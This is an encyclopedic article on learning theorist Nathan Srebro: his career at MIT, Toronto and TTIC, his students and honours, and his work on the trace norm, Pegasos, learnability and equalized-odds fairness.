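# Nathan Srebro: career and work in learning theory

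## Education, posts, students and honours

Nathan (Nati) Srebro is a computer scientist who works on the theory of machine learning. He holds the Lenore Blum chair in computer science at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a small graduate institute, and is a part-time professor at the University of Chicago. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2004. In its *Biography* of him, TTIC credits him with bringing the trace norm (also called the nuclear norm), a measure of how complex a table of numbers is, into machine learning. It also credits him with work on fast training methods, on equalized odds (the requirement that a classifier make its errors at the same rates in every group of people), and on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Srebro has argued that deep learning owes much of its success to a built-in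 tendency of the training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others.

His field, learning theory, is the mathematical study of how much data and computation a program needs to learn a task from examples. A mail program, for instance, can learn to recognise spam from messages its owner has marked. If it merely memorised those messages, it would classify them all correctly but be no help with new mail. Generalization is how well a predictor fitted to some examples does on new ones. Sample complexity is the number of examples, here marked messages, that the program needs to reach a given accuracy. That number grows with the variety of rules the program considers. If one rule on a list of N never errs, and messages arrive independently from the same stream, then (1/ε) · ln(N/δ) marked messages are enough to ensure that, except with probability δ, every rule on the list that fits them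 all will err on at most a fraction ε of new mail. With ε and δ both set at 0.01, a list of a thousand rules takes about 1,150 messages and a list of a million about 1,840. Allowing complicated rules therefore increases the number of examples needed. Regularization addresses this by adding a preference for simpler rules to the search for one that fits the marked messages. The program then favours a rule based on a few telltale words over one with a separate clause for every message.

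### From the Technion to MIT

Srebro met Danny Lewin at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Lewin, who later co-founded the internet company Akamai, started at MIT two years before Srebro and, on visits to Israel, tried hard to persuade him to come too. Srebro suspected that Lewin had also done some persuading at MIT. Lewin died in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Srebro (2004) dedicated his doctoral thesis, *Learning with Matrix Factorizations*, to Lewin's memory and wrote in it, "Without Danny, I would not be at MIT".

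The oldest paper Srebro lists in *Online Publications and Other Material* is one from January 1999, written with the geneticist Eric Lander, on locating disease genes. For his master's degree he worked on algorithms with David Karger. In his thesis, *Maximum likelihood Markov networks* (Srebro, 2001), he looked for the network of dependencies that best fits a set of data while staying simple enough to compute with. He dates the thesis October 2000, and MIT's catalogue dates the degree February 2001. He and Karger published a paper on the same problem in January 2001, and Srebro published one of his own in August.

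Srebro's move into machine learning began about five years before he finished, when he walked into Tommi Jaakkola's office, slightly nervous, with ideas he thought were new. Jaakkola showed him that they were a special case of something much broader, which already seemed to be completely understood. Srebro got over this in a few days and went back, prepared to work on something else. At the end of that second meeting, Jaakkola asked about the original ideas, which he had apparently found quite interesting.

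Jaakkola became his supervisor. Karger continued to advise him unofficially on theory after what Srebro called "my desertion to machine learning". Alan Willsky was "somewhat of a second adviser", and in their hour-long meetings Srebro had to summarise his work and think about what in it was important. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, and Naftali Tishby, who applied information theory to learning, sat on the committee. Srebro submitted the thesis on August 16, 2004.

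The thesis is about approximating a large table, such as viewers' ratings of films, by the product of two smaller ones. Srebro traced it to questions from Amir Ben-Dor. He had first worked on such problems with Ben-Dor and Zohar Yakhini, without recognising them for what they were. He wrote that he did much of the thinking on the Fung Wah and Lucky Star buses, cheap coaches between the Chinatowns of Boston and New York.

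Several people he thanked appear again later in his career. Karen Livescu, who reviewed almost every word he wrote over six years, and Greg Shakhnarovich, a co-author, are now fellow professors at TTIC. Percy Liang wrote several papers with him on the networks from the master's thesis and is now at Stanford. Adi Shraibman, who had discussed the trace norm with him, co-wrote a 2005 paper with him about it.

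### Toronto, Haifa and Chicago

After MIT, Srebro became a postdoctoral fellow in the Machine Learning Group at the University of Toronto. He worked there with Sam Roweis, and in March 2005 they wrote a report on models of text whose topics change over time. He then worked with Roweis and Shakhnarovich on clustering, the sorting of unlabelled data into groups. Their 2006 paper examined two separate obstacles to clustering: too little data to reveal the groups, and too little computing power to find groups that the data do reveal. Srebro has continued to study data and computation together, and his University of Chicago profile lists the statistical and computational sides of machine learning, and the interaction between them, as his research interest.

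He was also a visiting scientist at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa before he came to Chicago. He published a fair amount of biology in these years. He had already worked on grouping genes by their activity and on short duplications in mammalian genomes, and in December 2006 he and several colleagues, including Tishby, presented models for predicting HIV's resistance to drugs.

Srebro joined TTIC in January 2006, according to the speaker's biography in Princeton University's notice of the talk *The Power of Asymmetry in Binary Hashing*. The Toyota Technological Institute in Nagoya, Japan, founded TTIC as an independent computer science institute, which officially opened in 2003. TTIC is on the University of Chicago's campus, and a March 2003 agreement allows students at each institution to take courses at the other.

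The institute was still very new when he arrived. It had enrolled its first three doctoral students in September 2004 and, according to TTIC's *Timeline*, awarded its first doctorate only in September 2009. Srebro became its first director of graduate studies before it had awarded any doctorates. From 2013 to 2014 he was an associate professor at the Technion, where he had met Lewin. He has held visiting positions at the University of California, Berkeley, at the Swiss federal institute EPFL in Lausanne and at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, and has been consulting faculty with Google and Microsoft. TTIC gives no dates for these posts.

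In November 2025, TTIC announced that Srebro would succeed David McAllester as Lenore Blum Professor (TTIC, 2026). McAllester was one of the institute's first hires, in 2002, and its first chief academic officer. He is now its first professor emeritus. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum paid for the chair, and for a second one in Manuel Blum's name, with a gift in 2023. The gift was TTIC's first major private donation, and the two chairs are its first endowed professorships.

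Official pages differ on Srebro's affiliation at the University of Chicago. In the 2025 announcement, TTIC describes him as a part-time professor of statistics and computer science. His TTIC home page and the University of Chicago's profiles instead list computer science and the Committee on Computational and Applied Mathematics. Statistics and computer science is the safer description because the announcement is the most recent dated source among these.

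His current interests, according to the university's data science pages, include understanding deep learning through optimization, distributed learning across many machines, and algorithmic fairness. TTIC's official biography of him contains no statement on AI risk, safety or regulation.

### Students, postdocs and collaborators

TTIC's *Research Group* page for Srebro lists nine former doctoral students, and two more have finished since it was last updated, in about 2023 or 2024. The table includes all eleven. The posts shown for the first eight come from that page, so some of those eight will have moved.

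| Doctoral student | Thesis | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Rina Foygel Barber | *Prediction and Model Selection for High-dimensional Data* | Professor of statistics, University of Chicago |
| Karthik Sridharan | *Learning from an Optimization Viewpoint* | Associate professor, Cornell |
| Andrew Cotter | *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* | Senior research scientist, Google |
| Avleen Bijral | *Data Dependent Convergence for Distributed Stochastic Optimization* | Data scientist, Microsoft |
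| Behnam Neyshabur | *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* | Senior research scientist, DeepMind |
| Jialei Wang | *Homogenous and Coupled Distributed Learning* | Quantitative researcher, Two Sigma |
| Heejin Choi | A thesis on structured prediction | Software engineer, Google |
| Blake Woodworth | *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* | Postdoctoral researcher, Inria (France) |
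| Omar Montasser | *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* | Assistant professor, Yale |
| Gene Li | *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* | Quantitative researcher, Two Sigma |
| Kumar Kshitij Patel | *What Makes Local Updates Effective* | Postdoctoral associate, Yale |

The thesis titles follow Srebro's interests fairly closely, with low-rank matrices and optimization first and deep learning and robustness later. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, argued that the training method plays a key role in how well deep networks generalize, an idea that became one of Srebro's main themes. Shakhnarovich sat on that thesis committee, as did Srebro's co-authors Yury Makarychev and Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

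Montasser finished in June 2023 and, according to a TTIC profile, spent a year at Berkeley before taking up the post at Yale. Li was a doctoral student from 2019 to 2025 and worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Patel, who also began in 2019, had Lingxiao Wang as a second adviser and studied how to train one model across many machines that each hold different data.

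TTIC's *PhD Candidates* page lists Srebro as adviser to current students Nirmit Joshi and Dimitar Chakarov, as well as Marko Medvedev and Xiaohan Zhu from the University of Chicago. Joshi won an Apple fellowship for doctoral students in April 2026. The page also lists Srebro as adviser to Nikos Tsilivis of New York University, but Tsilivis earned a doctorate in a research group at NYU before becoming a fellow at TTIC, and so is not one of Srebro's own doctoral students.

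TTIC lists four former postdocs whom Srebro hosted, alone or with a colleague. Weiran Wang, co-hosted with Livescu, stayed from 2014 to 2017 and then joined Amazon's Alexa group. Pritish Kamath was there from 2019 to 2021 and left for Google. Xiaoxia Wu, co-hosted with Rebecca Willett, was there in 2021–2022 and then joined Microsoft. Gal Vardi, at TTIC from 2022 to 2024, is now an assistant professor at the Weizmann Institute and still writes papers with Srebro.

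TTIC also appoints early-career scientists as research assistant professors, and some of them have been among Srebro's closest collaborators. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, now a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is the most important of them for Srebro's work on training methods. The two first published together in 2007, with Yoram Singer, and were still publishing together in 2013. Ambuj Tewari, now at the University of Michigan, held such a post from 2008 to 2010, according to his author profile at The Conversation, and wrote with Srebro and Sridharan on how fast learning can go. Suriya Gunasekar, later at Microsoft Research, and Steve Hanneke, later at Purdue University, were also research assistant professors at TTIC.

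Ohad Shamir, now a professor at the Weizmann Institute, is another long-standing collaborator. The group's page lists him among former students, interns and visitors. In 2009 Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan published two papers at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), one of them on what makes a problem learnable. Shamir and Srebro later worked on spreading training over several machines.

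Srebro also wrote with Salakhutdinov on the trace norm, starting in 2010. He worked on sample complexity with Sivan Sabato and Tishby, who had been on his thesis committee. Avrim Blum, whom TTIC appointed interim president in 2025, was a co-author in 2008, nine years before he joined the institute.

ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 122 publications on its *Srebro, Nathan* page. The latest papers, from 2025 and 2026, cover topics including language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, and Joshi is first author on several of the papers from those years.

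### Honours

Srebro's first prize was the best student paper award at the 2001 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), for *Maximum Likelihood Bounded Tree-Width Markov Networks*, which he wrote alone after his master's thesis. In 2008 he and Shalev-Shwartz won the best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) for *SVM Optimization*, which showed that more data can shorten training. Srebro has since posted a corrected version with a list of errata.

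In 2017, *Pegasos*, a 2007 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro on a fast way to train a classifier, received an honorable mention for ICML's ten-year Test of Time Award. The conference's awards page lists a paper by Sylvain Gelly and David Silver as the winner and a paper by Hanneke as another honorable mention (ICML, 2017). TTIC's biography of Srebro wrongly says that he received "a ten-year Test of Time award at ICML", and the institute repeated this when it announced the chair. TTIC's own list of honours gives an honorable mention, so the error seems to come from shortening the entry for the biography.

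In 2019 two of Srebro's papers won best student paper awards at COLT, one with Montasser and Hanneke and the other with Woodworth. TTIC's biography lists "multiple Best Paper awards" at COLT, ICML and UAI, but the UAI award and both 2019 COLT awards were for student papers. The institute lists a full best paper award at COLT 2021 under Woodworth's name.

In 2022, Srebro, Blum, Makarychev and Julia Chuzhoy received a Phase II research grant from TRIPODS, a US National Science Foundation programme for the mathematical and computational foundations of data science. In 2023, Patel, Joshi, Wang and Srebro earned an honorable mention for best student paper at an ICML workshop on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

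## Matrix factorization and fast training methods

### Dependencies between variables

Srebro's master's thesis concerns Markov networks, which represent the dependencies in a data set as a graph, with a point for each variable and a link between any two that depend on each other directly. In 1968 C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu showed how to find the best-fitting network among trees, which are graphs without loops. They weighted each possible link by the mutual information of its two variables, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and chose the tree with the largest total weight. This tree makes the observed data most probable, and a computer can find it quickly.

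A tree can miss dependencies that involve three or more variables, though. For example, if people flip the two switches of a stairwell lamp at random, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it. Every link therefore has a weight of zero. Srebro allowed wider graphs, which can represent such three-way dependencies. Their tree-width, which is one for a tree, limits how many variables the model can relate at once, and the computation the network requires grows exponentially with it. In *Maximum Likelihood Bounded Tree-Width Markov Networks* (2001), Srebro showed that the fit of a wider graph is still a sum of weights, one for each group of mutually linked variables, provided the graph has enough extra links to give every long loop a shortcut. He also proved that finding the best graph is NP-hard even for tree-width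 two, so no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP.

Srebro and Karger found an approximation algorithm instead. For any fixed tree-width k, it runs in polynomial time and achieves at least 1/(8ᵏ · k! · (k+1)!) of the best possible gain in log-likelihood over a model with no links. For tree-width two, that guarantees only 1/768 of the gain, and Srebro called the ratio "rather weak".

### Filling in a table of ratings

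In his doctoral thesis Srebro again started from a limit on complexity that made the exact problem hard. This time he replaced the limit.

His main example is a table of film ratings with a row for each viewer, a column for each film, and gaps where viewers have not rated films. The task is to predict the missing ratings. A factor model assumes that a few factors, such as a taste for action or for romance, explain most of the ratings. Each viewer and each film has a number for each factor. To predict a rating, the model multiplies the viewer's number by the film's number for each factor and adds the results. The table of predictions is X = UV′, where U holds the viewers' numbers, V holds the films' numbers, and V′ is V with its rows and columns swapped. The rank of X is the smallest number of factors that can produce it.

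If the table has no missing entries and squared error measures the fit, the singular value decomposition gives the best table of a given rank. It splits the table into a sum of rank-one tables, each with a strength (its singular value), and one keeps the strongest few. This method doesn't work directly when entries are missing. The task then becomes weighted low-rank approximation, in which each entry's error has its own weight and a missing entry has a weight of zero. In 2003, Srebro and Jaakkola proposed a procedure that fills the gaps with guesses, computes the best low-rank table, takes new guesses from that table, and repeats. But uneven weights can create local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists. In his thesis, Srebro showed that measures of fit other than squared error lead to the same problem.

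His alternative was to limit the size of the numbers in U and V and leave the number of factors free. This leads to the trace norm, which has two equivalent forms:

‖X‖tr = σ₁ + σ₂ + … = the minimum of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all U and V with UV′ = X

Here σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of X, and ‖U‖², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of U. The factor form is also important in Srebro's later work on the implicit bias of gradient descent toward matrices with small trace norm.

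Suppose three entries of a 2×2 table are 1 and the fourth is missing. Filling the gap with 1 gives a trace norm of 2, filling it with 0 gives 2.24, and filling it with −1 gives 2.83. In general, a fourth entry x gives √(4 + (1 − x)²) if x is at most 1, and 1 + x if it is larger. The minimum is at x = 1, so the method fills in 1. The factor form gives the same value, since U and V can each be a single column of two ones, and half of 2 + 2 is 2. Rank is also lowest at 1, where the table has rank one, but every other value gives rank two. Since 0.99 and −1 give the same rank, a search procedure can't use rank to tell which is closer to the minimum.

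Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola (2004), in *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization*, turned this into a method for predicting ratings. For ratings that are either +1 (like) or −1 (dislike), it finds the X that minimizes

‖X‖tr + c · Σ max(0, 1 − YX),

where the sum runs over the observed entries, Y is the actual rating, X is the prediction for the same entry, and c sets the balance between fit and simplicity. The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero only if the prediction has the right sign and a size of at least 1, so the method asks for a safety margin as well as a correct answer. For ratings of one to five stars, Srebro used four thresholds in place of the single cut at zero and fitted them separately for each viewer.

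This objective is convex, meaning that the average of any two solutions scores no worse than the average of their scores. Any local minimum is therefore the best solution overall. A rank limit makes the problem non-convex. A 2×2 table with a single 1 in the top left corner has rank one, and so does a table with a single 1 in the bottom right, but their average has rank two, which exceeds a limit of one. All three tables have a trace norm of 1. Earlier researchers had proposed the trace norm as a convex substitute for rank, as Srebro acknowledged. He added a justification from learning theory, with bounds on the error in predicting unseen entries.

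The thesis also uses the max-norm, a stricter norm related to the trace norm, in the same objective. The trace norm limits the rows of U and V only on average, so a few rows may be large, whereas the max-norm limits every row. The max-norm of X is the smallest possible product of the length of U's longest row and the length of V's longest row, over all factorizations of X. Like the trace norm, it is convex.

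Srebro tested both norms on the 100 viewers and 100 films with the most ratings in a public MovieLens data set. He compared them with weighted low-rank approximation and K-medians, a clustering method. He divided the ratings into four parts and tested on each in turn after training on the other three, choosing the settings by cross-validation on the training data. On average the new methods predicted the wrong number of stars for 54.8% of the test ratings, against 55.8% for the older ones, and their average error was 0.673 stars against 0.687. They made fewer wrong predictions on all four parts and had a smaller average error on three. These are small gains on a small data set, and they provide little evidence about the trace norm in particular, because cross-validation selected the max-norm in seven of eight cases.

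Speed was a bigger problem, because fitting a model with the version of the hinge loss used for all eight of these results took eight to nine hours. Srebro reported in *Maximum Margin Matrix Factorization* that standard solvers could handle tables of only a few hundred rows or columns. In 2005 he and Jason Rennie optimized the objective directly by following its gradient. This made it feasible to use large film-rating data sets, on which the method substantially outperformed others.

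### Uneven ratings

The guarantees in the thesis assume that the observed ratings are a uniform random sample of the table. Real ratings are not sampled uniformly, because some people rate far more films than others and some films receive far more ratings. Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2010) showed in *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World* that this can make predictions based on the trace norm much worse.

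According to *Learning with the Weighted Trace-norm under Arbitrary Sampling Distributions* (Foygel, Shamir and colleagues, 2011), about n · log n uniformly sampled ratings are enough for a table with n rows and n columns, but the worst case of uneven sampling requires somewhere between n^(4/3) and n^(3/2). With a million rows and columns, ignoring constants, the worst case requires between 100 and 1,000 ratings per row, compared with about 14 under uniform sampling.

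Salakhutdinov and Srebro's correction multiplies each row and column of X by the square root of its share of the ratings before taking the trace norm. In the factor form, the penalty on a viewer's numbers is then proportional to how many films that viewer has rated. They reported significant gains on Netflix data, which has about 100 million very unevenly distributed ratings that fill only 1.2% of the table.

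The weighted trace norm can also fail. Suppose the sample has 1,000 ratings, and one entry, whose true value is 0, has a one in 1,000 chance of being drawn each time, while no other entry in its row or column is ever drawn. The weights on that row and column are then so small that predicting 1,000 for the entry gives a weighted trace norm of just 1. The sample misses the entry more than a third of the time, and nothing in the method then rules out this prediction. Foygel and colleagues fixed this by averaging each row's share of the ratings with the share it would have if ratings were spread evenly across rows, and doing the same for columns. They proved a guarantee for the smoothed version under any pattern of sampling, and it also did better on the Netflix and MovieLens data.

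### Pegasos

The hinge loss in maximum-margin matrix factorization comes from the support vector machine, a classifier that multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. If one holds the viewers' numbers U fixed, fitting V amounts to training a separate support vector machine for each film. Training means finding the weights w that minimize

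(λ/2)‖w‖² + the average of max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩) over the training examples,

where x is an example's list of features, y is its label, ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted total, and λ controls how strongly the method prefers small weights.

Most solvers in use in 2007 took longer as the training set grew, often more than in proportion. Pegasos uses stochastic gradient descent: it makes many small corrections, each from one randomly chosen example. At step t the step size is η = 1/(λt), and the rule is:

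- if y⟨w, x⟩ < 1, replace w with (1 − ηλ)w + ηyx
- otherwise, replace w with (1 − ηλ)w

Every step shrinks the weights, and a step on an example that lacks the full margin also moves them towards classifying it correctly. Suppose λ = 0.1, w starts at (0,0), and the only example is x = (1,0) with label +1. Its total is 0, which is below 1, and the first step size is 10, so w becomes (10,0). At the second step the total is 10, which is above 1, so w only shrinks, by half, to (5,0). If the example keeps coming up, w shrinks to (1,0) by the tenth step, which is the best answer for this problem. It then shrinks slightly too far and moves back and forth around that value, by smaller amounts in the long run.

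These numbers leave out an optional projection, which shortens w to length 1/√λ whenever it is longer than that. Here the projection would shorten (10,0) to about (3.16,0). Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro included it in the 2007 version of *Pegasos*. In the later journal version, Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues proved almost the same guarantee without the projection and saw no major difference in experiments.

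Pegasos needs about 1/(λε) steps, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the minimum. Earlier analyses of stochastic gradient descent for this problem gave a bound of about 1/ε² steps. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many steps with Pegasos, compared with a hundred times as many under the earlier bounds. The improvement comes from the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², which makes the objective curve upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. With step sizes of 1/(λt), most of the terms in the error bound cancel from one step to the next. The remaining terms are proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, or roughly ln T, and averaging over T steps divides this by T.

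Each step takes time proportional to d, the number of non-zero features in an example. The total time is about d/(λε), which does not include the number of training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues timed Pegasos on three large tasks against SVM-Perf (a fast solver from 2006) and stochastic dual coordinate ascent (which other researchers proposed after Pegasos).

| Task | Training examples | Pegasos | Dual coordinate ascent | SVM-Perf |
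|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics abstracts | 29,882 | 0.04 s | 0.03 s | 0.1 s |
| Reuters news | 781,265 | 0.16 s | 0.36 s | 3.6 s |
| Forest cover | 522,911 | 0.32 s | 0.20 s | 4.2 s |

Pegasos took longer on forest cover than on the larger Reuters task, which fits the theory, since λ was a hundred times smaller for forest cover. It was faster than SVM-Perf on all three tasks, but dual coordinate ascent was faster than Pegasos on two of them. Support vector machines often use kernels, functions that compare pairs of examples and allow curved boundaries between classes. With kernels, the running time of Pegasos does grow with the number of training examples.

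### More data, less training time

In *SVM Optimization* (2008), Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro asked whether extra training data could reduce the time needed to reach a given accuracy on new examples. They observed that more data should never increase that time, because someone who can reach 5% error in an hour with a thousand examples can do the same with ten thousand by ignoring nine thousand of them.

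They split a predictor's error into three parts. Approximation error is the error of the best predictor of the permitted kind. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample. Optimization error arises because training stops before reaching the exact minimum. With barely enough data, the approximation and estimation errors take up almost all of the allowed error, so the optimizer has to be extremely precise. More data reduces the estimation error, so training can stop sooner. This shortens total training time for Pegasos, since its steps take no longer on a larger data set.

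For a target error ε above that of some good predictor w₀, their bound on the training time with m examples is, up to constants and logarithms,

d / (ε/‖w₀‖ − C/√m)²,

where C is a constant. At the smallest m that permits the target error, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the bound is infinite. With 1.2 times that much data, it is about 130 times what it would be with unlimited data, and with four times as much it is only four times. Nearly all of the benefit comes early.

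In experiments on the Reuters and forest cover data, adding 10–20% more examples to a training set near the minimum size needed to reach the target error cut the training time by a factor of about five. On forest cover, four times as much data cut it by a factor of about ten. The older solver SVM-Light instead took longer with more data, needing 1,371 seconds on 330,000 Reuters examples and 4.4 hours on 700,000 to reach the same error. The experiments used the best λ for each training set size, chosen with the help of the test data, which the two admitted was "slightly cheating". A user who had to search for λ would need more time than these figures suggest.

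According to the errata, Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro miscopied one term of an inequality in the published proof and gave a wrong expression for the best λ. The resulting bound and the conclusions were correct as printed.

### Learning without uniform convergence

The standard explanation of why more data helps is uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, the training error of every candidate rule is simultaneously close to its true error, whatever the source of the examples. Choosing the rule with the lowest training error is then safe. Theorists knew that classification and regression problems are learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) showed in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that this equivalence does not hold for all learning problems.

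In their main example, a program must find the centre of a cloud of points but is given only some of each point's coordinates. Every point is at the origin, and a coin toss decides whether each coordinate of each point is visible. The loss is the distance from the proposed centre to the point, counting only visible coordinates. With ten points and 1,024 coordinates, the chance that at least one coordinate is hidden in all ten points is better than 63%. A proposed centre one unit from the origin along that coordinate has zero training error, but its true error is 1/2 because the coordinate is visible half the time on new points. With infinitely many coordinates, some stay hidden however many points the program is given, so uniform convergence fails. The four researchers made the failure unavoidable by adding a small extra term to the loss. The only candidate with the lowest training error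 then has a true error of at least 1/2, when 0.01 is achievable.

Learning still succeeds if one adds the penalty (λ/2)‖h‖², where h is the proposed centre, and lets λ shrink at the right rate as examples accumulate. Support vector machines use the same kind of penalty, but here it does not work by restoring uniform convergence, since bad candidates still fit the training data much better than they fit new data. Capping the length of h instead would not help, because the right cap depends on where the points are, which is not known in advance. The cap has to shrink to zero if all the points are at the origin and stay at one if they are all one unit away.

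Stability explains the success: the program's answer barely changes if one training example does. If the loss changes by at most L when h moves by one unit, then replacing one of m examples changes the gap between the objective's values at the old and new answers by at most 2L/m times the distance between them. The penalty makes the objective rise by at least λ/2 times the squared distance from its minimum. The two answers are therefore within 4L/(λm) of each other, and their losses on any example differ by at most 4L²/(λm). The loss on a training example is then almost what it would be if the example were new, so a low training error carries over to new data.

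Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that this holds well beyond the example. A problem is learnable exactly when some stable method exists whose training error approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows. The theorem does not provide a way to find a practical method of this kind. They described one procedure that learns whenever learning is possible, but it relies on random choices and is, in their words, "highly impractical".

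## Equalized odds and fairness between groups

A classifier that does well on average can still make most of its mistakes on one group of people. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a way to measure this and correct it in an already trained classifier.

One of their main examples is a lender. Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan and 0 for one who would not. Ŷ is 1 if the lender approves the loan, and A is the applicant's group, such as race.

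### What to equalize

The simplest rule is to leave A out of the data. This often changes little, because other features, such as the languages someone speaks at home, can reveal their group.

Demographic parity instead requires equal approval rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to a software toolkit, quotes a textbook's example of a company that hires this way. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that this can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

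Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1, each side is a true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the lender approves. With y = 0, each side is a false positive rate, the share of non-repayers whom it approves. Equality of opportunity is weaker and requires only that the true positive rates be equal. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

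Suppose each group has 200 applicants. In group 1, the lender approves 80 of the 100 who would repay and 20 of the 100 who would not. In group 2, it approves 30 of the 50 who would repay and 30 of the 150 who would not. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but the true positive rates are 80% and 60%, so the lender violates both criteria. Approving 40 of the 50 repayers in group 2, and the same 30 non-repayers, would satisfy equalized odds. The approval rates would then be 50% in group 1 and 35% in group 2, which violates demographic parity. Of the people approved, 80% would repay in group 1 and 57% in group 2.

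### Repairing a trained classifier

The lender cannot just approve ten more repayers in group 2, because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would repay. Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts the classifier's decisions without retraining it, using only its output and the applicant's group. To work out the adjustment, the lender needs past data on outputs, groups and outcomes.

The first case is a classifier that gives only a yes or a no. Each group is a point on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. In this example, the points are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.6). By overturning some decisions at random, the lender can move a group's point anywhere in a four-sided region. Its corners are the original point, (0, 0) for rejecting everyone, (1, 1) for approving everyone, and the point that results from reversing every decision.

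Equalized odds requires a point that lies in both regions. Group 2 can't reach (0.2, 0.8), but group 1 can reach (0.2, 0.6) if the lender rejects a random 4 in 15 of the group 1 applicants it had approved and approves a random 1 in 15 of those it had rejected. If both kinds of mistake count equally, this is the best repair available. It raises the number of mistakes from 90 to 110, and nobody in group 2 gains. Equality of opportunity can be met with 105 mistakes, by rejecting a random quarter of group 1's approved applicants, which brings both groups' true positive rates to 60%.

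With a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, the lender can choose a threshold and approve everyone above it. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and plotting the first against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The lender can achieve equality of opportunity without randomness by choosing a threshold for each group so that their true positive rates are equal.

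Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups, and the curves may meet only at their ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. The lender can reach points below a curve by randomizing between two thresholds. It rejects applicants below the lower threshold, approves those above the higher one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. Only points under every group's curve are available to all groups, so the group whose repayment the score predicts worst limits which points the lender can use.

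*Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls randomizing a classifier's predictions "intuitively disturbing", and randomizing does mean that two people with the same score and group can get different answers. Hardt and colleagues defended the overall approach by arguing that it gives the lender an incentive to improve, since the lender loses money until it predicts better for the badly predicted group and, unlike the applicants, can collect better data. But in the example some applicants also lose out, because 20 fewer repayers in group 1 get loans.

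They also proved that the repair is the best possible if the score is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, including the group. Any classifier that uses the full data and satisfies equalized odds can be matched by one that uses only the score and the group. The new classifier replaces each applicant's features with those of a random person who has the same score and group, then applies the original classifier. Among people with the same score and group, the features contain no further information about repayment, so the error rates don't change. If the score is only close to the true probability, in the sense that its ROC curves are close to the ideal ones, the repaired classifier is close to the best.

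### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues tried the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. A person counted as in default if they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so approving a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much (82/18) as rejecting a non-defaulter.

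| Criterion | What is the same for every group | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | The true positive rate | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Both the true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The approval rate | 69.8% |

Race-blind lending cost the lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, it made loans much harder to get for black people than for white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this disparity. Equality of opportunity removed it for less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost more than equality of opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender could not use that extra accuracy.

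The percentages do not estimate what a real lender would lose, because they count default on any account, which is much more common than default on a new loan. At the score where 18% of people defaulted on some account, the default rate on new loans was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it showed the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

### Same statistics, different causes

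Hardt and colleagues themselves proved that criteria like theirs cannot distinguish some situations that seem very different morally. They described two.

In the first case, the groups contain different shares of repayers, and an applicant's financial record depends only on whether they are a repayer. The most accurate score adds a bonus for belonging to the group that repays more often, which looks like profiling, while a score based on the record alone satisfies equalized odds.

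In the second, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself. Using it seems less objectionable, but it violates equalized odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender has to lower the richer group's scores and raise the poorer group's, which is a form of affirmative action.

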